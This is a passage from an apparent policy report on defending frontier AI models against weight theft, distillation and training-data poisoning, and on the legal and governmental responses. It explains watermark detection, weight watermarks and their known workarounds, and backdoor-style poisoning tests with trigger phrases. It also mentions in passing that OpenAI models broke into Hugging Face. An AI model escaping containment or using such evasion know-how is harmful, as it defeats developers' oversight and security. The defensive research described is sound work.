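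Someone who opens an account with a stolen card has little claim to honest service, but the developer may also wrongly suspect a legitimate customer. A customer who sees a refusal can complain or go elsewhere, while one who gets a secretly worse answer may rely on it. Announcing the policy in general terms doesn't solve this. Anthropic announced its plan, but users still couldn't have told whether it had affected a particular answer. Researchers also objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations.

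Visible safeguards have drawbacks too. WinBuzzer notes that they may be easier to probe and may catch more honest requests by mistake. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. But testers who see a notice can at least identify which results to leave out.

Secretly giving worse answers is therefore hard to reconcile with honest service unless the developer is almost certain that only a distiller will receive them. A developer with that much certainty could close the account instead. The best argument for altering the answers is that distillers quickly replace closed accounts, while a distiller that doesn't notice the change will keep paying for bad data.

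### Decoys inside the developer's own systems

A developer can also plant false files for an intruder to find. The simplest decoy is a file that nobody needs for work, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens it. If 1% of the files in a store were decoys, an insider who copied 1,000 files at random, about as many as Linwei Ding took from Google, would have less than a 0.01% chance of avoiding them all. Honest employees and AI agents searching the same store would also set off alarms, and someone would have to investigate each alarm.

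A false training recipe could do more damage, because a rival might have to use compute to find out that it fails. It could also mislead the developer's own researchers. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a list of the fakes, which spies would then want to steal.

### Marks that pass into a student model

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A text *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice. One common scheme uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each token, and makes the model slightly favour green tokens. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

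*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the pattern. Without a watermark, it was difficult to show that a model had trained on another's answers in the most realistic conditions. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test. The developer feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and records whether the token it considers most likely at each position is green. A model that had never encountered the watermark should pick green about half the time, so for G green predictions out of n:

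- z = (G − n/2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

If 5,200 of 10,000 predictions are green, the z-score is 4. A model not trained on the marked text would score that high only about once in 30,000 tests. The tester must exclude repeated phrases, because a model may copy a green token from earlier in the text without having learned the pattern.

This kind of test could link a developer's answers to a particular product, providing evidence that the September advisory lacked. It would be easiest to run on models with published weights, which include many of the best Chinese models. But people also post AI-written text online, so a rival that scrapes the web could pick up the watermark innocently. A developer could reduce this problem by using a separate key to watermark answers sent to suspected accounts.

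Watermarks may be easy to remove. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. Distillers who clean up collected reasoning before training on it might remove a watermark without trying to.

### Marks in stolen weights

Brown and colleagues tested three defences against theft of the model itself. One, training the model to resist compression, made it only slightly harder to compress.

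The second defence keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. For example, if a model multiplies two weights, 6 and 4, to get 24, the server can later change them to 12 and 2, which give the same result. A thief who copies the 6 before the change and the 2 after it gets 12 instead of 24. But the correct product stays the same, and in a real model a thief can use such fixed quantities to convert pieces copied at different times back to a common form.

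Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and made the layer useful again with tens of training steps. Rebuilding a whole model the same way looked much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

The third defence was a *forensic watermark*, a hidden message in the weights. It was 128 bits long and recorded when and where that copy of the layer was in use, such as the data centre or server. Brown and colleagues spread the message over R randomly chosen weights and changed each by a tiny amount:

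- change per weight = 6σ ÷ √R

Here σ measures how much the layer's weights normally vary. With a million chosen weights, each changes by only 0.6% of σ. In simplified form, the developer reads the message by adding up the chosen weights with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The ordinary values mostly cancel, leaving a total of around σ√R, while the changes add up to 6σ√R.

Adding the mark to a layer took a tenth of a second. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Brown and colleagues preferred this defence because it took little compute and was reasonably robust, whereas the other two either gave little protection or had a known workaround.

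The watermark doesn't stop a theft, and the test was mild. The watermark had to survive only about 1/800 as much training as it took to repair the smaller compressed model, and the test didn't include deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief with two differently marked copies of the same model could compare them and find many of the altered weights.

Someone also has to examine the stolen weights to find the mark, which is easy if the thief publishes them. A different mark in each copy that Meta gave to outsiders might have shown whose copy leaked in 2023. A state that runs a stolen model on a secret network gives the developer nothing to examine, and a company abroad may ignore even convincing proof unless a court or government can reach it. But a developer that recovers the mark can use it, without a court, to find out which server the thief broke into.

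## What governments can do about theft and poisoning

A developer can close accounts and limit uploads, but it can't arrest a thief, keep chips from a rival or make other companies protect their models. Governments can do all three to some extent. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws with other kinds of theft in mind, and few of those laws mention poisoning.

### Prosecuting thieves and saboteurs

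The main US law against stealing weights or methods is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding under it with both trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, and economic espionage, which carries up to 15. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Owners can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under either law, information counts as a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer with careless security may have a weaker case.

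The 1996 act applies abroad if the thief is American or if part of the crime took place in the United States. But US courts can't imprison suspects who stay in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. A rare exception is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft engine technology. Belgium arrested him in 2018 and extradited him. A US court sentenced him to 20 years, but the United States sent him back to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

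Charging people who will never stand trial still has some value, because it makes evidence public and makes it risky for them to travel. Governments can also penalise companies they can't prosecute. For example, ABC News reported in 2026 that the United States had imposed sanctions on five Chinese firms tied to Ding. Criminal law works well enough against insiders who live in the country, and they were among the thieves RAND's experts worried about most.

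Existing law works less well against distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that neither the Defend Trade Secrets Act nor the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is likely to be enough against state-backed copying on an industrial scale. One reason, according to The Strategist, is that distillation reproduces a model's behaviour without copying its code, so the usual legal tests for infringement fit it badly.

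Poisoning through public data is even harder to prosecute. An employee who tampers with a training run has clearly damaged the employer's system, as in the Beijing case that ended in a sentence of almost six years. A saboteur who posts false documents on their own website hasn't broken into anything, because the developer's crawler collected the documents. A prosecutor could argue that the saboteur meant to damage the developer's computers, but would have to prove that intent and show that the documents changed the model.

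### Keeping chips from a thief

Chip controls reduce what a thief can do with a stolen model, though they don't prevent the theft. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Congress may tighten these restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill had not yet passed.

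Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to align the rules for remote access with those for shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800,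 so:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar hardware. With 760 chips, it would have taken about five months. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power from one data centre to distil models and run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly. Linked data centres count as one. A company could rent from several unlinked ones, but it would struggle to use them for a single large run.

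Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that chips sold there will end up in China. Many American buyers are exempt from this requirement. The government is taking comments until 19 January, so the details could change.

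Critics say chip controls push customers towards Chinese suppliers and speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but Huawei is expected to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so customers can't switch in large numbers yet.

Another objection is that chip controls may encourage the theft they are supposed to make less useful, because a company that can't buy enough chips to train its own frontier model has more reason to steal one or copy its answers. The controls probably do encourage distillation, which saves training compute, but they encourage the theft of weights less, because the thief still needs chips to run the model for many users. Chip controls therefore work best alongside good security and measures against distillation.

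The November rule also removed the export control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. The Biden administration had added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the January rule. The control would have done little against hackers, who would ignore a licence requirement. It would mainly have let the government set conditions on where developers could legally store their weights abroad.

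### Penalties for distillation

On 23 April 2026, the White House science office sent federal agencies a memorandum on distillation. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The administration promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold those entities accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS urged the White House to state which legal powers it would use.

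The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes how it would work:

1. Within 180 days, the government decides which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which have sold them access through fraudulent accounts.
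2. It reports to Congress 30 days later, updates the report every year for three years, and publishes a list of attackers.
3. A committee of officials votes on whether to add each attacker to the *Entity List*, which restricts what American companies can export to it.
4. The president may also freeze an attacker's property and ban transactions with it.

The assessment would be useful even without penalties, because outsiders still can't tell how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model. The government would have to examine the question case by case.

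However, the bill defines an attack very broadly. The version introduced in April includes using a model's answers without permission to train another model, in breach of the owner's terms of service, even if the user gave their real name and collected only a few answers. A British academic who trained a small model on Claude's answers to test Anthropic's defences could meet the definition, unless Anthropic had given permission. Developers would therefore help determine, through their terms of service, what counts as a threat to national security.

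The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Supporters can reply that officials would have no reason to list an academic, and that the penalties are optional. Requiring fraud or large-scale collection in the definition itself would be safer, since Anthropic's evidence against the Chinese companies includes plenty of both.

The Entity List is also unlikely to deter anyone. Zhipu was already listed when, by Anthropic's account, it collected 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in 17 days. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The listing had made it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but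 distillation requires only accounts, which resellers provide.

Freezing a company's property would do more damage, including to Americans. According to the joint report, American businesses, from start-ups to the largest firms, are adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to customise. Just Security warns that sanctions could affect payments and hosting, and raise hard legal questions for companies with products built on those models. It suggests limited licences and time to wind down existing business. The committees argue that waiting would be worse, citing the $5 billion programme to remove cheap Chinese equipment from American telephone networks after years of warnings.

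*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the United States had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. A bill described in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) would take the milder approach of having NIST write guidance on defending against distillation.

Martindale reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors and electronics, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025. American officials therefore have to consider whether punishing a few AI companies is worth a wider trade dispute. According to Just Security, leaving the decision to the president has an advantage because the president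 could offer to hold back sanctions if the companies stopped. But the companies know that the president could also drop the matter in exchange for something unrelated.

### Making developers protect their models

Governments can penalize thieves and also require developers to meet security standards. Without such requirements, a company may spend too little on security, because much of the benefit goes to the public and because it could fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions.

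*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), looked at how the United States enforces security in other industries. It identified four elements that a system of rules needs, and found that companies comply less when any of them is weak.

| Element | What it involves | What happened where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A body with legal powers, experts and enough staff | The health regulator lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while data breaches rose |
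| Security requirements | Specific measures, or goals that each company decides how to meet | Officials left their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than ten years |
| Verification | Inspections, audits, scans and incident reports | Health providers assessed themselves, and audits later found that many lacked basic safeguards |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, public naming | The law behind the chemical plant rules expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce them |

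The nuclear industry has the strongest system. A company can't run a reactor without a licence, and the regulator can suspend or revoke it. Operators have to report events that could compromise security, and inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems.

Frontier AI would be easier to inspect than health care in that there are far fewer organisations to cover. The health regulator at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or one for every 17,000. If there were ten frontier developers, 60 investigators would be enough to assign six to each. But they would need rare skills, and they would often lack an official standard to inspect against. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels 2 to 4 with existing standards and found gaps in several important areas, including upload limits and confidential computing.

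Mitch and colleagues describe four options for securing AI. A law could require developers of high-risk models to register them, submit security plans and accept government inspections and test attacks. The government could instead buy AI only from companies that meet its standards. The industry could run its own certification scheme, or the government could leave security to the companies and offer them help. Mitch and colleagues expect only the law to protect models across the industry from foreign states, but they also expect it to be the biggest burden.

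Those ratings are judgements, since the researchers had too little data to tell which existing systems produce the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. But they have good evidence against relying on self-assessment. American defence contractors also certified their own cybersecurity at first, and a 2019 audit found that some didn't use multifactor login.

The strongest argument against mandatory security is that it could slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on. A rule that binds every American company keeps security from putting any of them at a disadvantage to each other, but not to foreign competitors. Small companies may also struggle to comply, and large ones may treat the rules as a checklist and do no more. Mitch and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for models trained with more compute, and security goals instead of fixed measures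 where companies differ. This would spare small developers, but it doesn't address the concern about Chinese competition. The best reply to that concern is that American developers gain little from being slightly faster if China can steal their results.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The requirement has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

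A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Each company that signs it sets a security goal stating which attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any others the company expects. The code leaves companies a lot of discretion about state spies, whom Anthropic's August risk report put outside the scope of its current safeguards. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

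The act also addresses poisoning by requiring companies that make "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to take appropriate measures against tampering with training data and pre-trained models. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for many of those systems.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a document that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. They must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a spy who quietly copied a model would not normally trigger that duty. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January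 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

None of the three major federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they would require of developers.

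| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | How it bears on securing models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Requires adequate security for the most capable models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Requires rapid reports of safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
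| MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |

The three federal proposals focus more on what models might do than on who might steal them. Approval before release would come too late to protect unreleased models, which spies may want most. Evaluators inside a company could notice poor security earlier, but they would also add to the number of people with access to its secrets. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Measures that keep a model from getting out, such as isolated networks and upload limits, could also make it harder to steal.

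### Helping developers directly

Governments have information and skills that companies can't buy. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign state is prioritizing AI weights, or that a particular hacking group has started looking at AI companies. Mitch and colleagues found that people in industry often can't use what the government sends them. One interviewee said the government shares too many technical details that companies can get elsewhere, and not enough about which states are targeting them and how hard those states are trying. Companies also find it confusing to deal with so many agencies.

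Mitch and colleagues recommend choosing one agency as the main contact and giving security clearances to some company staff. Agencies can also write short unclassified summaries of secret reports. A cleared employee can learn more but may not be able to share it with the engineers who need to act on it.

In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies and agencies would exchange information about threats. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set it up. The centre could help with poisoning as well as theft, because a developer that finds a poisoned dataset could warn others before they train on it. But Mitch and colleagues point out that companies made little use of many earlier government sharing schemes, and suggest first asking AI developers what they need.

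Competition law is another obstacle. Developers are cautious about sharing information on distillation because they fear regulators will accuse them of colluding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. In 2014 US competition authorities assured companies in a statement that they could share cybersecurity information, and Congress wrote similar protection into law a year later. Just Security calls for the same kind of statement and law for AI. The protection should be narrow, because developers who discuss suspicious accounts could easily move on to discussing prices or customers.

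**Vetting.** Companies can't check their staff against intelligence files, but the government can. It already screens some private workers, including transport workers, and could do the same for AI staff with access to the most sensitive weights. This would give officials influence over whom AI companies employ. Officials might reject people for reasons they won't disclose, so applicants would need a way to appeal.

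**Attacks staged as tests.** With a developer's permission, government hackers could break into its network and report how they did it. Mitch and colleagues name the NSA and CISA as agencies that could help. Few private testers can imitate a top intelligence service as well as people who work for one. Companies may be wary of showing their weaknesses to the NSA, which also spies on foreign computer networks, so the terms of the test should forbid the agency to keep or use what it finds.

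Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar exercise for poisoning, in which private security firms try to poison a frontier model. Nobody has published results from such a test, and the largest model in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters. The testers could try to implant a harmless behaviour, such as switching languages after a rare phrase, and the developer could train a separate copy so that no customer received the poisoned model. Training a full-scale copy would cost as much as training the product, so they would probably have to test poisoning during fine-tuning or on a smaller model.

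**Research.** Companies have little reason to pay for research that mainly benefits national security. The US government funded TrojAI, but the programme ended with the problem unsolved for the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend new programmes led by three managers, one each for detecting subverted models, securing the computers that train them, and catching bad behaviour while a model is in use. They also want NIST to write voluntary guidance on protecting models from tampering. Research is slow and may fail again, but it costs little compared with what developers spend on training. Developers in other countries could also use the published results.

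### Promises between states

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. G20 leaders made a similar commitment that November.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the promise may not have been the cause. The decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement, and China was reorganising its military hackers at the time. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and that December prosecutors charged two men with hacking technology companies for Chinese intelligence over more than a decade.

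The wording also leaves gaps. A state that steals a model for its military can say it wasn't seeking a commercial advantage. The wording fits distillation even less well, because the American agencies have said only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it supported them. The Strategist argues that governments should respond together to state-sponsored theft and make clear that using AI doesn't create an exception.

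No widely accepted rule explicitly mentions the sabotage of training data. The closest rules are among the voluntary norms that UN members endorsed in 2015. Under these norms, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. They should also protect the supply chains of computer products and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions", a phrase that describes backdoors well.

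The rule on infrastructure would apply more clearly if governments classed important AI systems as infrastructure. In a related proposal, The Strategist recommends that Australia extend its infrastructure law to AI supply chains, with audits in proportion to a system's importance. The law barely addresses where training data come from or which models a company depends on.

There is good reason to doubt that states would keep a promise not to poison each other's data. Poisoning is done in secret and often looks like an accident, so neither side could check that the other was complying. A state that wants to deter a rival by threatening sabotage would also not want to give up that option. A narrow agreement might still be possible on public datasets and medical models, since poisoning them could hurt the attacker's own companies and patients. Such an agreement would at least give other countries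 a shared reason to respond when a state is caught breaking it.

### What secrecy costs

Many of these measures would make AI research more secret. The best argument for secrecy is that a published method helps every rival at once, and that no law or security measure can take it back. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it. If AI starts to speed up its own development, as some developers expect, a single method could be worth much more than one was in 2017. A government might reasonably ask companies not to publish such a method, even though the researchers who found it would lose recognition.

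Supporters of openness can point out that security itself depends heavily on published work. Carlini and colleagues' warning about expired domains, for example, led several dataset maintainers to add checks. If the researchers had kept quiet, a spy might have found the same weakness and used it. Openness also helps the leader, who learns from other people's papers, and it lets the public check companies' claims about their models. Secrecy may delay rivals by only a few months if they are already close to finding the same method.

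These arguments apply to different kinds of research. A paper about how poisoning works mostly helps defenders, who are many and often unprepared, while a detailed recipe for training a frontier model mostly helps the few companies with enough chips to use it. A government could therefore discourage publication of such recipes without restricting research on poisoning. Some cases are harder, such as a paper that describes a new attack before anyone has a defence. In these cases, researchers usually warn the affected companies before publishing.

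**Hiring from abroad.** The United States depends heavily on foreign researchers. According to the think tank MacroPolo, people with first degrees from China made up 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those with first degrees from the United States. If the United States drove many foreign researchers away, they could take more knowledge to its rivals than spies would steal.

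There are also serious reasons for caution about some foreign staff. A government can threaten an employee's parents or offer the employee a good job at home, and Chinese law obliges citizens to support the country's intelligence work. Employers can't easily check what someone did abroad. Even loyal employees may be vulnerable to this pressure, so caution doesn't have to imply that they are dishonest.

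Nationality is a poor way to find spies. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from a rival country. Six employees are spies, and five of those come from that country. If the developer treated all 1,000 as suspects, it would suspect 995 innocent people along with the five spies, and it would miss the sixth. The real numbers are unknown, but spies are presumably rare in any group.

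The United States has tried something similar. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics over undisclosed links to China. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage. Several cases collapsed, including one against the MIT professor Gang Chen. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias, although it defended the prosecutors' motives. Supporters could fairly say that the threat was real and that some cases ended in convictions for theft.

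A developer can take the threat seriously without singling out a nationality. If only 200 of its 5,000 employees can reach the most valuable weights and methods, it can check all 200 thoroughly, ask each of them about foreign pressure and offer help to anyone who reports it. It can also watch for suspicious behaviour. Google could have distinguished Ding from thousands of honest colleagues by his uploads to a personal account and his second job as a chief executive, but not by his nationality.
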